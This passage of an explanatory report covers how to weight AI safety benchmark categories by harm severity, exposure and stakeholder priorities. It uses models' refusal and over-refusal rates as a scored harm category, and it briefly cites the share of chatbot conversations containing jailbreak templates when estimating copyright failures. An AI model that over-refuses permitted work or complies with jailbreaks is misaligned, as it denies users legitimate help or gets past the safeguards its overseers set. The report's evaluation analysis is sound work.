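| Chance that a failure leads to a payment | 0.2% | 3,944 US copyright suits a year against about 2 million takedown notices |
| Loss per payment | $31,591 | 202 awards of statutory damages in US courts, 2011 to 2020 |

The product is about $14,000 a year. Yu and colleagues rounded each factor to a power of ten, or to half of one, and got $10,000.

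The failure rate is one of the better-supported factors, though the direct-request result suggests it could be five times too low for users who simply ask. The 1% has much weaker support. It is the share of conversations with any common jailbreak, and Yu and colleagues use it because they have no figure for copyright jailbreaks. The 9,845 uses come from seven jailbreak templates, several of them openly erotic and none about copyright. The figure also excludes direct requests for copyrighted text.

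The chance of a payment is probably the least reliable factor. Rights holders send takedown notices when they find copies on the internet, but a chatbot's answer usually appears on one person's screen, where no rights holder will see it. The table's figures imply 219 failures and 0.44 payments a year, or a successful claim about every two years against a site with a thousand daily users. That seems far too many. But a publisher that sues an AI company may sue over thousands of outputs at once, and multiplying a small chance by the cost of one ordinary case doesn't account for that.

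The loss figure reflects the size of a typical award, because Yu and colleagues averaged the logarithms of the awards. An expected loss requires the ordinary average, which a few huge awards can raise far above the typical one. In their data, an award two standard deviations above the mean on the logarithmic scale is about $2.9 million. If the awards follow a lognormal distribution (a bell curve on that scale), the ordinary average is about 13 times the typical award, or roughly $400,000. The expected liability would then be about $180,000 a year, with every other factor unchanged. However, many lawsuits end without an award of damages, which lowers the estimate.

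Yu and colleagues present the calculation as an illustration and encourage others to use their own figures, so the $10,000 is not suitable for a budget. The calculation does help show where better data would matter most. A more precise benchmark would hardly improve the estimate as long as the assumed chance of a payment might be wrong by a factor of a hundred or more.

A platform that is only choosing between two models on copyright can ignore most of these problems. The other four factors are the same for both models, so the one that fails less often has the lower expected liability. The weak factors matter again when the platform has to weigh copyright against another category or decide how much a filter is worth.

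### Total burden and burden per user

Yu and colleagues built a benchmark for US teenagers' mental health and used it to estimate each model's burden on the country. A GPT model and a Claude model had the same below-standard rate, 12.5%, but the GPT model's estimated burden was about 14 times as large.

The reason is that far more teenagers use ChatGPT. The platform shares come from *Teens, Social Media and AI Chatbots 2025* (Faverio and Sidoti, 2025), a survey in which 59% of US teenagers reported using ChatGPT and 3% reported using Claude. That difference alone would make the GPT model's burden almost 20 times the Claude model's. The estimate is only 14 times as large, so the Claude model's burden per user must be 1.4 to 1.5 times the GPT model's, presumably because its below-standard answers were more serious. Severity can therefore differ between models as well as between categories,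 and a deployer who uses the same $s_k$ for every model will miss this.

Total burden is useful to a regulator deciding which company to investigate first, because a fault in a product that millions of teenagers use deserves attention before the same fault in a product that few have tried. A school choosing a model for its counselling service should compare harm per user instead, because the same pupils will use the service whichever model it picks. The Claude model looks 14 times safer on total burden, but the GPT model looks safer per user.

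In Gemini's row, Yu and colleagues state a platform share of 10%, but the burden they report fits a share of 23%, which is also what Faverio and Sidoti found. The 10% is probably a mistake. Recalculating the burden with it would give less than half the reported figure.

Even the correct shares are a rough measure of exposure. They count teenagers who ever use a chatbot, so someone who tried Gemini once counts as much as someone who talks to it every night. The shares for the six chatbots in the survey add up to 128%, because many teenagers use more than one.

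The number of young people at risk is also uncertain. Yu and colleagues used an estimate of 5.4 million from *Use of Generative AI for Mental Health Advice Among US Adolescents* (McBain, Bozick and colleagues, 2025). It covers the 13.1% of people aged 12 to 21 who had asked a chatbot for help when sad, angry or nervous. About 3.4 million of them were aged 18 to 21, the group with the highest rate, and about 2 million were under 18, or 8% of their age group. In Pew Research Center's *How Teens Use and View AI* (2026), 12% of teenagers reported getting emotional support from chatbots.

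How often these users ask matters as much as how many there are. Of the 112 users in McBain and colleagues' sample, 41 asked at least monthly, 28 at least weekly and 10 daily or almost daily. If those answers mean one, four and thirty requests a month, the ten daily users make about two thirds of all requests, so a national estimate of exposure would depend mostly on those ten people.

A year later, the number of users had risen to 8.2 million, according to RAND's *Nearly 1 in 5 U.S. Adolescents and Young Adults Use AI Chatbots* (2026). But only 42.8% of them asked at least monthly, according to Becker's Behavioral Health's *1 in 5 youths, young adults seek mental health advice from AI*. The share in the earlier survey was 65.5%, so there were about 3.5 million monthly users in both years. A burden estimate based on everyone who has ever asked would rise by half, while one based on monthly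 users would not change.

### Harms too rare to appear in the data

Some of the worst harms may never appear in a log. If a category is absent from a sample of $n$ independent conversations, its true prevalence could still be as high as about $3/n$, with 95% confidence. For a log the size of WildChat, that is about 3 in a million. At that rate, a service with 100 million conversations a year could receive nearly 300 such requests, and a model that failed on 3% of them would produce about nine failures. An estimate based on the log would put those failures at zero, even though they might matter more than everything else in the sum if the category is help with nerve gas.

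Failure rates have the same limit. Claude 3 Sonnet refused every self-harm prompt in Yu and colleagues' data, so its calibrated frequency is zero. The other models' refusal rates suggest there were about 90 of these prompts. With no failures in 90 attempts, the true failure rate could still be above 3%. Haiku and Opus showed 2.2%, so the data can't establish that Sonnet is safer than either of them on self-harm.

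A safety margin doesn't help here, because zero multiplied by any margin is still zero. A deployer can instead put the upper bounds into the formula and check whether the result is tolerable. For a catastrophic harm it often won't be, since the bound on prevalence is loose and the severity is enormous. In that case, the deployer could set a floor for the category and test the model on many more prompts of that kind. Harms that nobody has thought of are harder to deal with, because a harm without a category has no term in the sum. Yu and colleagues found that 81% of benchmarks test only for known, predefined risks.

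## How can stakeholders' harm priorities be elicited?

The expected-harm formula requires a severity for every hazard category. A bank can look up what a leaked account cost it last year, but no record shows how much worse a wrong dose is than a hateful remark. A hospital that wants both in one score has to ask people, such as its doctors and patients. For the formula, it has to find out how many times worse they consider one harm than the other, but many methods reveal only which one they consider worse.

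| Method | What the hospital asks | What the answers give |
|---|---|---|
| Anchored rating | How bad is one dosing error, compared with these familiar harms? | An order, unless the familiar harms have known sizes |
| Ranking | Which harm is worst, which comes next, and so on? | An order |
| Forced choice | Which of these two is worse? | An order, unless the amounts of harm vary between questions |
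| Delphi | Any of these questions, repeated after people see each other's answers | Whatever the question gives |
| Swing weighting | How much is one cut in failures worth, compared with another? | Numbers that can be multiplied by failure rates |
| Fitting to labels | Is this request safe to answer? | Numbers, but only for use inside the fitted model |

### Rating harms against familiar ones

The easiest method is to ask people to rate each harm on a scale. Because one person's 6 may be another person's 4, researchers often attach examples, called anchors, to points on the scale. In *Particip-AI*, Mun, Jiang and colleagues (2024) asked 295 US adults to imagine a future use of AI, describe the harm it might do through failure or misuse, and rate that harm from 1 to 8. The anchors included, in order, jaywalking, theft, arson and terrorism. Harms from uses at work averaged about 5.8, and harms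 from uses in personal life about 4.4.

Anchors like these make it easier to compare different people's answers. But as with benchmarks' severity levels, the answers give only an order unless the spacing between levels is known, so averaging them can mislead. For example, a harm that two people both rate 4 has the same average rating as a harm that one rates 1 and the other rates 7. If each step up the scale means ten times as much harm, though, the second harm is about 500 times as bad on average.

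The benefit scale in the same survey had its own anchors, from a free meal to stopping a war. Uses at work averaged about 4.9 for benefit and 5.8 for harm. We can't conclude from this that the harm outweighs the benefit, because nobody has established that a 5 on one scale balances a 5 on the other.

### Rankings and forced choices

A ranking of harms doesn't show how much more one matters than another, but it may be enough to choose a model. Suppose a hospital panel ranks the value of equal cuts in four failure rates, putting dosing errors first, followed by privacy leaks, hateful content and over-refusal. The panel's weights for these harms then fall in the same order.

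| | Dosing errors | Privacy leaks | Hateful content | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model C | 2% | 4% | 5% | 8% |
| Model D | 3% | 5% | 4% | 8% |
| Running total, C | 2 | 6 | 11 | 19 |
| Running total, D | 3 | 8 | 12 | 20 |

Neither model dominates the other, because D is better on hateful content. But C's running total is lower at every step, so C scores better under any weights that follow the panel's order. Any such weights are a mixture of four sets: all the weight on the top category, or equal weights on the top two, the top three, or all four. C scores better under each set, so it also scores better under any mixture of them. If the running totals had crossed, the panel would have had to say how much more it cared about dosing than about hate.

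Choosing between two things at a time is easier than ranking a long list. In *The Constitutional Coverage Trilemma in AI Governance*, Mitic, Sedahmed and colleagues (2026) recruited 1,789 US adults to make such choices and analysed the answers of 1,649. They compared five values rather than harms: safety, helpfulness, honesty, autonomy and equity. In one scenario, a user with little money saved has had a bad day and wants a resignation letter. The participant chooses whether the AI should write it at once, which respects the user's autonomy, or first go through the user's finances, which Mitic and colleagues count as helpfulness.

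Five values make ten pairs. Each participant saw every pair twice, with the options in reverse order the second time, so that someone who always picked the first option would contradict themselves. On average, people made the same choice both times for 79% of the pairs, compared with the 50% expected from random clicking. They spent nine seconds longer on the pairs where they switched. Mitic and colleagues take this as a sign that people switched because they found the two options about equally good, rather than because they weren't paying attention.

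They then gave each person a profile, which is the share of that person's consistent choices that went to each value. These profiles mostly reflect the order in which someone ranks the values, not how much weight they give each one. Each value appears in only four of the ten pairs, so someone who answers every pair according to a fixed ranking gets 0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 and 0, whether they care about safety slightly more than honesty or a hundred times more. Mitic and colleagues gave the same test to AI models and found that none put more than half its weight on any value. But even a model that chose safety every time and answered all the pairs consistently would get only 0.4 for safety, and the highest safety score was 0.394, so the result is little evidence of how strongly models favour safety.

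Choices between pairs of harms can show how much worse people consider one than the other if the amounts vary. For instance, a hospital could ask whether one dosing error is worse than two privacy leaks, then raise the number of leaks until people change their answer. Discrete choice experiments vary several outcomes at once. *Strengthening the evidence-base of integrated care for people with multi-morbidity in Europe* describes an experiment in which people choose between two care programmes that perform poorly, averagely or well on each outcome. Statisticians can use many such choices to estimate how much of one outcome people would give up for another. Weighing many outcomes together takes mental effort, which limits how many an experiment can include, so the same project also used swing weighting for its longer lists.

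Another approach is to ask how strongly people prefer one item to another. *Stakeholder priorities for sustaining operations and maintenance of school sanitation facilities*, a study in Kampala, explains the analytic hierarchy process, which uses a nine-point scale and treats the answers as ratios. Suppose a panel gives dosing errors a 3 over privacy leaks and privacy leaks a 3 over hate. To be consistent, it should give dosing errors a 9 over hate. If it gives a 5 instead, the method finds the weights that best fit all three answers, here about 0.64, 0.26 and 0.10. It also computes a consistency index, which is zero for perfectly consistent answers and about 0.02 for these. The weights can be multiplied only if the panel meant "three times as important" when it chose 3, and the index can't confirm this, because a panel could answer consistently while meaning something else.

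### Expert panels in rounds

The Delphi method lets people revise their answers without meeting. Experts answer anonymously, read a summary of everyone's answers and reasons, and answer again. This can clear up misunderstandings about definitions, and the anonymity keeps a famous participant from swaying the others. The question the experts answer determines whether the results can be multiplied.

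Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, ran three rounds with 272 experts from 37 countries in late 2025, and 214 of them completed all three. The study covered 24 risks, including loss of privacy, false information and AI-enabled weapons. For each risk within their expertise, the experts spread 100 points over five levels of harm to show how likely each level was over the next five years. The anchors for the top three levels included these:

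| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss |
|---|---|---|
| 3, substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million |
| 4, severe | up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion |
| 5, catastrophic | more than 1 million deaths | more than $100 billion |

The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe, assuming no new efforts to reduce them. Dangerous AI capabilities had a mean severity of 3.49 and a 21.5% chance of catastrophe. False information had almost the same mean severity, 3.44, but a 12.8% chance of catastrophe.

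Averaging the severity ratings treats the five levels as evenly spaced, but their dollar anchors rise by a factor of 100 from substantial to severe and 1,000 from severe to catastrophic. If each catastrophe costs the minimum of $100 billion, the expected loss from catastrophes alone is $21.5 billion for dangerous capabilities and $12.8 billion for false information. The first figure is nearly 70% higher, even though the two risks look equally bad on the five-point scale. However, the uncertainty ranges for their chances of catastrophe overlap.

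The dollar version works only if the anchors within a level are equally bad, and Saeri and colleagues doubt that they are. They suggest that permanent authoritarian rule, which the rubric puts in the catastrophic level alongside a million deaths, may be closer to 100 million deaths. The thresholds for deaths and money are also hard to reconcile. If a million deaths are as bad as a loss of $100 billion, one life is worth $100,000, a price few people would accept if asked directly. Saeri and colleagues tested the scale on six experts beforehand and adjusted it, but they think proper agreement on the anchors would need a separate Delphi study.

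They also asked the experts how vulnerable 14 sectors of the economy were to each risk. Health care had a median rating of 4 out of 5 for loss of privacy, discrimination and overreliance on AI. Finance stood out for fraud, security flaws and system failures. Hotels and restaurants generally got a 2 or 3. A hospital could use these ratings to check that it hasn't forgotten a category of risk, but the ratings come from AI specialists, and nurses or patients might have answered differently.

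The order of the risks also depended on the question asked. Overreliance and unsafe use ranked eighth when Saeri and colleagues asked all the experts to pick the three risks that worried them most, but twentieth by severity. Part of the difference may be due to who answered, since only experts in a given risk rated its severity.

### Swing weighting

Decision analysts developed swing weighting to get numbers that can be multiplied. People value a change from a stated bad level to a stated good one, rather than saying how important something is in general. *Use of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis in options appraisal of economic cases* (2024), a UK government guide for civil servants, explains why with the example of buying a family car. Safety should have little weight in a choice between cars that are about equally safe, even though most buyers consider it very important.

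Imagine that a hospital panel is choosing a chatbot, and that the worst candidate might fail on 10% of test prompts in each of four categories. The facilitator goes through the following steps:

1. The panel imagines a chatbot with all four failure rates at 10%, and picks the one it would most like to cut to 0%. It picks dosing errors, and that cut gets 100 points.
2. It compares the same cut in each of the other categories with the cut in dosing errors. It gives privacy leaks 60 points, hateful content 20 and over-refusal 20.
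3. The facilitator divides each number by the total of 200, which gives weights of 0.5, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1.

The panel can check its weights by considering a trade. If cutting privacy leaks from 10% to 0% is worth 60 points, the panel should be barely willing to let dosing errors rise from 0% to 6% in return. If the doctors find that trade unacceptable, 60 is too high. With these weights, Model C scores 3.5% and Model D 4.2%, so C is safer, as the ranking had already shown.

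The points belong to the swings, so the size of each swing matters. Suppose that no candidate fails on more than 2% of hate prompts, and that the panel gives 20 points to a cut from 2% to 0%. Each percentage point of hate is then worth ten points, as much as a percentage point of dosing errors. If $p_k$ is the number of points and $r_k$ the size of the swing, the weight on the failure rate is

$$w_k \propto \frac{p_k}{r_k}$$

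and the weights become about 0.36 for dosing errors, 0.21 for privacy, 0.36 for hate and 0.07 for over-refusal. A facilitator who forgot to divide by the swing would give hate less than a third of its proper weight.

This calculation also assumes that every percentage point within a swing is worth the same. A hospital might value the drop from 1% to 0% far more than the first percentage point, because its pharmacists could stop checking every answer only at 0%. The UK guide makes the same straight-line assumption in its simple version and leaves curves to a fuller one.

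Some evidence suggests that swing weighting and plain ratings give different results. *Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis (MCDA) Models in Health Technology Assessment of Orphan Drugs*, a review of methods for assessing drugs for rare diseases, describes a study in which Fedyaeva and colleagues interviewed 25 Russian health officials twice, a week apart. The officials rated ten criteria independently on a ten-point scale and also weighted them by swings, and the two methods ranked the criteria differently. With so few people, some of the difference could be due to chance or to officials changing their minds. Still, a quick survey of importance may not give a hospital the same answer as a swing-weighting session.

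Stakeholders usually give their priorities in a half-day workshop with a trained facilitator, but they can also fill in a questionnaire. In *Developing and validating a multi-criteria decision analytic tool*, researchers surveyed people about the value of cancer trials. Each criterion had a worst and a best level. Respondents ranked the improvements between those levels, then gave up to 99 points to each improvement below the top-ranked one. A questionnaire reaches more people, but no facilitator is there to notice if a respondent ignores the ranges between levels and rates the criteria's general importance instead.

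AI researchers have started to use the method. *Integrating Clinical Priorities into the Technical Validation of Machine Learning Classifiers* (2026) applies swing weights to the evaluation of software that screens patients for opioid misuse. The panel of five experts was simulated, so the paper offers a template for hospitals but no evidence of what clinicians care about.

### Counting exposure once

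Cutting a failure rate is worth more if the situation where the failure occurs comes up often. A swing weight, which measures the value of such a cut, therefore already includes exposure as well as severity, and multiplying it by exposure counts exposure twice. The rating of a single incident, such as one dosing error, does not include exposure, so it must be multiplied by exposure.

For example, suppose the hospital expects the following requests each month. The last column shows the panel's weights after an analyst multiplies them by exposure again and rescales them to sum to 1.

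| Category | Requests | Failures prevented by a cut from 10% to 0% | Points per failure prevented | Weight | Weight with exposure counted twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dosing errors | 1,000 | 100 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.47 |
| Privacy leaks | 200 | 20 | 3 | 0.3 | 0.06 |
| Hateful content | 20 | 2 | 10 | 0.1 | 0.002 |
| Over-refusal | 5,000 | 500 | 0.04 | 0.1 | 0.47 |

The mistake makes over-refusal as important as dosing errors and almost removes privacy from the score.

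The column of points per failure is also a check on the panel's weights, since it implies that one hateful message is ten times as bad as one dosing error. The panel may believe this, but it more likely forgot how rarely hateful content comes up. Swing weights account for exposure only if the people setting them have the right exposure in mind. A facilitator would do better to ask the panel to compare "100 fewer dosing errors a month" with "two fewer hateful messages a month" than to compare two cuts from 10% to 0%.

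### A precedent in drug policy

*Drug harms in the UK* (Nutt et al., 2010) describes a one-day workshop in which a committee of experts scored 20 drugs from 0 to 100 on 16 criteria, nine for harm to the user and seven for harm to others, and then weighted the criteria. Heroin, crack cocaine and methamphetamine were the most harmful to users. Alcohol ranked as the most harmful drug overall, largely because of its harm to others, where it scored 46 points to heroin's 21, the highest of any drug.

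Caulkins, Reuter and Coulson (2011), in *Basing drug scheduling decisions on scientific ranking of harmfulness*, argued that the overall score combined two incompatible quantities. In their reading, the committee had scored harm to users per person, but harm to others mostly for the whole country. Tobacco got 26 points overall and GHB, a sedative used as a party drug, got 19. Britain had about 8.5 million smokers and 50,000 GHB users, so few people would believe that tobacco did only a third more harm to the country. In terms of the hospital's score, the committee had included exposure in some categories and left it out of others.

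The committee may not have seen it that way. Lawrence Phillips, a decision analyst, later ran a similar workshop in the United States, which Broman and colleagues (2026) describe in *US drug policy does not align with experts' rankings of drug harms*. Some of the 17 experts wanted to score the harm to each user separately from the number of users. Phillips told them that the experts in earlier studies had considered both together, and they did the same. If experts and critics can disagree about whether a published score includes exposure, a hospital should write down whether its own scores will include it before its panel gives any points.

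Caulkins and colleagues also object to adding up the criteria at all. They argue that a drug that is both addictive and deadly is far worse than the sum of the two, because an addictive but otherwise harmless substance is no more worrying than water, and a deadly substance that nobody wants is no more worrying than arsenic. A chatbot's failures can interact similarly. A wrong dose does more damage if the chatbot also discourages the patient from calling a doctor, and a weighted sum doesn't capture this. Caulkins and colleagues recommend a table that shows each kind of harm separately, with different rows for the same drug under different policies. But someone still has to weigh the columns against each other, as with the separate results for robots.

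The choice of panel members also affects the results. An earlier British panel ranked khat, a leaf that people chew as a stimulant, as the least harmful drug on its list. In *Toward an Improved Multi-Criteria Drug Harm Assessment Process and Evidence-Based Drug Policies*, Dubljević (2018) suspects that the experts knew little about it. Khat is rare in Western countries outside Somali, Yemeni and Kenyan communities, where long-term users suffer addiction and oral cancer. He would add drug users, pharmacists and family doctors to the panels. The US workshop partly did this by including three people who had recovered from drug problems. A hospital panel without patients could similarly underrate a harm that staff seldom see, such as the humiliation of an unexplained refusal.

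Dubljević reports that Nutt answered critics by saying a method's drawbacks are no reason to abandon it when nobody has proposed an alternative. Caulkins and colleagues did propose one, but Nutt has a point, because a government that refuses to weigh the harms of drugs openly will still ban some drugs and permit others, and the weights behind those decisions will be harder to identify.

### Learning weights from labelled examples

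People who struggle to say how many times worse one harm is than another may find it easy to judge a concrete case. Li, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *SafetyAnalyst*, built a system that works backwards from such judgments to weights. It decides whether a chatbot should answer a request. A language model first lists who might be affected if the chatbot complied, what harmful or beneficial actions might follow, and what effects these might have. It labels each effect by its likelihood, its extent (how severe it is) and whether it would be immediate. A formula then multiplies the weights for each effect's labels and adds up the results:

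$$\text{harmfulness} = \sum_{\text{effects}} \gamma \; w_{\text{action}} \; w_{\text{likelihood}} \; w_{\text{extent}} \; w_{\text{immediacy}}$$

Here $\gamma$ discounts benefits, which count as negative. The system classes a request as unsafe if the total is above zero.

The formula has 28 adjustable weights. Sixteen are for kinds of harmful action, such as deception or defamation, and the rest are for likelihood, extent, immediacy and benefits. Li and colleagues fitted them to 500 requests from WildJailbreak, a collection of mostly artificial prompts, half labelled harmful and half benign. An optimiser adjusted the weights to match those labels as closely as possible. On six tests of harmful-prompt detection, the system averaged an F1 score of 81 out of 100, compared with 72 for the best specialised filter and 82 for GPT-4.

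Because there are so few weights, anyone can read them and object. Defamation got the highest weight of the 16 actions, above harm to children and self-harm. Effects from "significant" to "major" in extent all counted equally, and a benefit counted about 8% as much as a harm. A service for teenagers would probably reject both the top weight for defamation and the equal weighting of significant and major effects. In an ordinary filter, the same priorities would be spread over billions of parameters, where people couldn't read them directly.

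The strange weights also show a weakness of the method, which is that "safe" and "unsafe" labels may contain little information about how bad a harm is. When Li and colleagues randomly shuffled the labels for extent, the system's accuracy hardly changed, and on two of three tests it rose slightly. The equal weights for extent are therefore poor evidence that anybody considers a lasting injury no worse than a treatable one. To learn how to weigh severity, a hospital would need examples where severity determines whether the label is "safe" or "unsafe".

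Readable weights are easy to change by hand. Li and colleagues give the example of someone who asks how phishing scams work. The system scores the request at −0.05, just on the safe side of zero, because people could use the explanation to protect themselves. They suggest that a business could raise the weight on financial loss to bring the score above zero. However, financial loss is a type of effect, and the system's 28 weights don't cover types of effect. A bank could raise the weight on deception instead. The three largest harms in the example all fall under deception and add up to 0.35, so an increase of about 15% would be enough. That would also make the chatbot stricter about every other request that involves deception, including a customer's question about whether a message is a scam.

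Members of a particular group would label a few hundred requests, and the optimiser would fit the weights to their labels. Li and colleagues propose this but have yet to test it on groups with different values. They mention DICES, a dataset built to capture how people's judgments about the safety of AI conversations differ, as a step in that direction. The fitted weights would describe single requests, so they would not include exposure. They would also be unsuitable as category weights for a benchmark score, because they are meaningful only in combination with the system's own labels.

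### How far groups differ

People judge harms differently, so one hospital's weights may not suit another. In the forced-choice study, participants on average gave the five values nearly equal shares, but few individuals did. Safety came first for 33% of participants, honesty for 23%, autonomy for 19%, helpfulness for 18% and equity for 8%. Those who put equity first had the strongest preferences, with the widest gap between their first and second values. A single scale from cautious to permissive doesn't capture these differences well, since the best single line through the data explains only 35% of the variation. Mitic and colleagues studied only US adults who take online surveys, so the range across countries could be wider.

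Professionals with similar training tend to agree more. *Ranking the Harm of Psychoactive Drugs Including Prescription Analgesics* reports very similar ratings from 101 German addiction specialists, 76 from acute hospitals and 25 from rehabilitation clinics. Their overall ranking correlated at 0.73 with that of an earlier European panel, which rated alcohol and cannabis as more harmful than they did and ecstasy as less harmful. Dubljević reports a correlation of 0.87 between a Dutch panel and an early British one. Agreement among specialists does not guarantee that the public or their patients would agree with them.

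Some differences between groups come from facts rather than values. Alcohol topped the British and European drug-harm rankings, and shared the top places with methamphetamine in Australia and New Zealand. In the United States, Broman and colleagues found that fentanyl ranked first, with 90 points, followed by methamphetamine, crack and heroin. American experts could have reached this result while valuing lives the same way as British ones, because the 2010 British study did not include fentanyl and overdoses are a much larger problem in the United States.

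It can also be unclear whether disagreement reflects people's differing values or flaws in what they were asked to rate. When 20 paid annotators reviewed harms that SafetyAnalyst had predicted, they found the effects plausible in 54% of cases and the severity reasonable in 70%. Li and colleagues suggest that this may reflect differing values, but some of the predictions may have been wrong.

A hospital can separate disagreements about facts from disagreements about values by asking about each in its own question. If nurses and managers give privacy different swing weights, the facilitator can ask each group how many leaks it expects in a month and how bad one leak would be. Server records can settle a disagreement about the number of leaks. If the groups still differ on how bad a leak is, the hospital has to decide how to combine their weights, or whose to use.

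## Whose harm weights should count when stakeholders disagree?

The clinic is choosing between two models. Model A fails on 2% of medical-advice prompts and 10% of hate prompts, while Model B fails on 6% and 3%. Suppose its patients give medical advice a weight of 0.9, while its staff give it only 0.1 because they check important medical answers anyway and worry more about hateful messages. Both groups have their facts right, but the clinic can use only one model.

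### Averaging the groups' weights

An obvious solution is to average the weights. Waggoner (2026), in *A Theoretical Framework for Adaptive Utility-Weighted Benchmarking*, gives a formula for this. If $w_{hk}$ is the weight that group $h$ puts on category $k$, and $a_h$ is the importance of the group, the pooled weight is

$$\bar{w}_k = \frac{\sum_h a_h w_{hk}}{\sum_h a_h}$$

If patients and staff are equally important, medical advice gets a weight of 0.5.

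| | Weight on medical advice | Model A | Model B | Lower score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 0.9 | 2.8% | 5.7% | A |
| Staff | 0.1 | 9.2% | 3.3% | B |
| Average | 0.5 | 6.0% | 4.5% | B |

B has the better average score. Someone who saw only the last row would not know that B is twice as bad as A by the patients' weights, or that nobody at the clinic weighs the harms in the way that produces this score.

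Averaging the weights gives the same result as averaging the two groups' scores. B wins because the staff prefer it by 5.9 points, while the patients prefer A by only 2.9. But a point may not matter equally to both groups. A patient who takes a wrong dose may have far more to lose than a receptionist who reads an insult. Each group's weights sum to 1, so they show how the group divides its concern between the harms, not how much it has at stake.

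The importance values could correct for this, but someone has to choose them. Waggoner's framework takes them as given and suggests basing them on population size or institutional priority. In this example, A wins if the patients have just over two thirds of the total importance. A clinic with 5,000 patients and 50 staff would pick A if it weighted the groups by size, but it might pick B if its managers gave priority to the people who work with the chatbot every day.

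The result also depends on how the clinic divides people into groups. If it counts doctors, nurses and receptionists as three groups, each with the staff's weights, and gives all four groups equal importance, the weight on medical advice falls to 0.3. *The Last Vote* (2025) proposes pooling the priorities of seven groups and basing each group's importance partly on expertise. Affected communities form one group, while technical experts, academic researchers and industry representatives form three. Rewarding expertise would probably reduce the communities' share further, unless experience of a harm counts as expertise.

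Waggoner writes that no group can dominate unless its importance value gives it more authority. That is true only if every group's weights have the same total, which the framework doesn't require. If patients give medical advice 90 of their 100 points and staff give it 1 of their 10, medical advice gets 83% of the pooled weight even though the groups are equally important. The clinic can avoid this by rescaling each group's weights to sum to 1 before pooling them.

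The framework is theoretical, and Waggoner reports no experiments. The paper leaves the hardest parts of the clinic's problem, conflicts between groups and strict limits on particular measures, to future work.

### Floors, separate scores and orderings

The clinic could instead set a floor or report a separate score for each group. It could also use the method in *AI Harmonics* (Vei, Giudici and colleagues, 2025), which requires only that harms be ranked by severity.

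| Method | What someone has to supply | Result for the clinic | What it loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging | Each group's weights and importance | B | How badly one group does |
| Floor of 5% on medical advice | The category and the limit | A | Differences between models that pass |
| Separate scores | Each group's weights | A for patients, B for staff | A single answer |
| AI Harmonics | One ordering, and records of past harms | None | How much worse one harm is than another |

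The floor excludes B and protects the patients from being outvoted, but the staff could just as reasonably ask for a floor of 5% on hate, which would exclude A. With both floors, the clinic would have to reject both models. That might be the right decision, and an average could never have led to it. Floors also mean that a small difference can decide whether a model is rejected. If B's 6% came from a test with 1,000 medical prompts, its true failure rate could be anywhere from about 4.5% to 7.5%, so B might meet the floor.

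Separate scores show the disagreement, but the clinic still has to decide. A clinic that wants to avoid a very bad result for any group might have another reason to choose B, since the worst score either group gives B is 5.7%, while the staff give A 9.2%. Like averaging, this argument assumes that the two groups' points are comparable.

The clinic would also have to ask each group directly, since people may be poor judges of what others find harmful. In *Whose View of Safety?* (2025), men gave AI-generated images a mean harmfulness rating of 0.85 on a scale from 0 to 4, and women gave them 1.08. When the researchers asked how harmful other people would find the images, the mean rose to 1.24 for men and 1.33 for women, perhaps because participants imagined the people most likely to take offence.

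AI Harmonics avoids asking how many times worse one harm is than another. Vei and colleagues usually order groups of people by how serious it is when AI harms them. In their example, artists come lowest of nine groups and the general public highest. They then used 816 expert annotations of reported AI incidents to calculate how often each kind of harm affected each group. If $\bar{r}$ is the average rank of the groups that a harm affects, and $M$ is the number of groups, their score works out as

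$$\text{AIH} = \frac{\bar{r}}{M} - \frac{1}{2M}$$

Political and economic harm scored highest, at 0.85. Physical harm scored 0.73, and financial and business harm scored lowest, at 0.51.

Vei and colleagues say the score depends only on the order of the groups, but averaging ranks, like averaging severity ratings, treats every step as equal. For example, a harm that falls half on artists (rank 1) and half on the general public (rank 9) scores 0.5, the same as one that falls entirely on workers (rank 5).

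The method also requires everyone to accept one ordering of the groups. Vei and colleagues found that swapping up to five pairs of neighbouring groups hardly changed the ranking of harms. Five swaps is a small disagreement, since reversing an order of nine groups takes 36. Across all possible orderings, the score for physical harm ranges from 0.13 to 0.86. Even with an agreed ordering, the method would not settle the clinic's choice, because it ranks kinds of harm, not models. The clinic could use it to decide which harms to test for first.

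### The case for a common standard

So far, the weights have come from the clinic's own stakeholders. There are good reasons to have an outside body set one standard for everyone instead.

One argument for common weights is that they keep scores comparable. Ghosh and colleagues argue that common tests keep assessments consistent in quality and give organisations a baseline for measuring progress. Local weights make comparison harder. Model A scores 2.8% or 9.2% within the same clinic, depending on whose weights the clinic uses. Credo AI, which sells AI governance software, adapts benchmark scores to its customers' uses but still considers common benchmarks critical, partly because third parties can run them.

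A common standard also prevents deployers from choosing weights that make their product look better. *BenchScope* (2026) examined a ranking of more than 4,500 language models on six tests of capability. Moderate random changes to the weights changed the top model 19% of the time, and extreme changes did so 63% of the time. Instead of varying the weights at random, a company can search for ones that put its own model on top.

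*The Token Efficiency Index* (2026), which compares how efficiently organisations use AI, gives each organisation the weights that maximise its score, provided that no organisation scores above 1 under those weights. Under this method, both of the clinic's models would get a perfect score, because A's weight would all go on medical advice and B's would all go on hate. The method may be fair to organisations with different aims, but it wouldn't help a clinic choose a safe model.

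Companies can still game a common test. *The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) cites an interview in which Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, said that Meta's team had used different models for different benchmarks to improve the Llama 4 family's results. But when everyone uses the same test and weights, outsiders can at least run the test themselves and compare the results.

People outside the deployment need protection too. If the clinic's chatbot helps someone stalk a former partner or make a nerve agent, the victims will probably be neither patients nor staff, and nobody in the clinic's survey represents them. Such requests are also rare at a clinic, so they will have almost no weight in its score unless the clinic sets their severity extremely high.

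Finally, some harms are grave in every setting. Li, Mire and colleagues (2026), in *PluriHarms*, asked 100 people to rate how harmful 150 requests to an AI model were, from 0 to 100. Requests involving harm to children, self-harm or crime tended to get higher ratings. People disagreed most about requests in the middle and upper-middle of the range, which suggests they would agree more easily on rules for the gravest harms. But the evidence about those harms is thin, because the researchers deliberately chose mostly borderline requests, with only one or two at the very top of the range, and told participants that a request about trafficking children should count as 100.

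### The case for local weights

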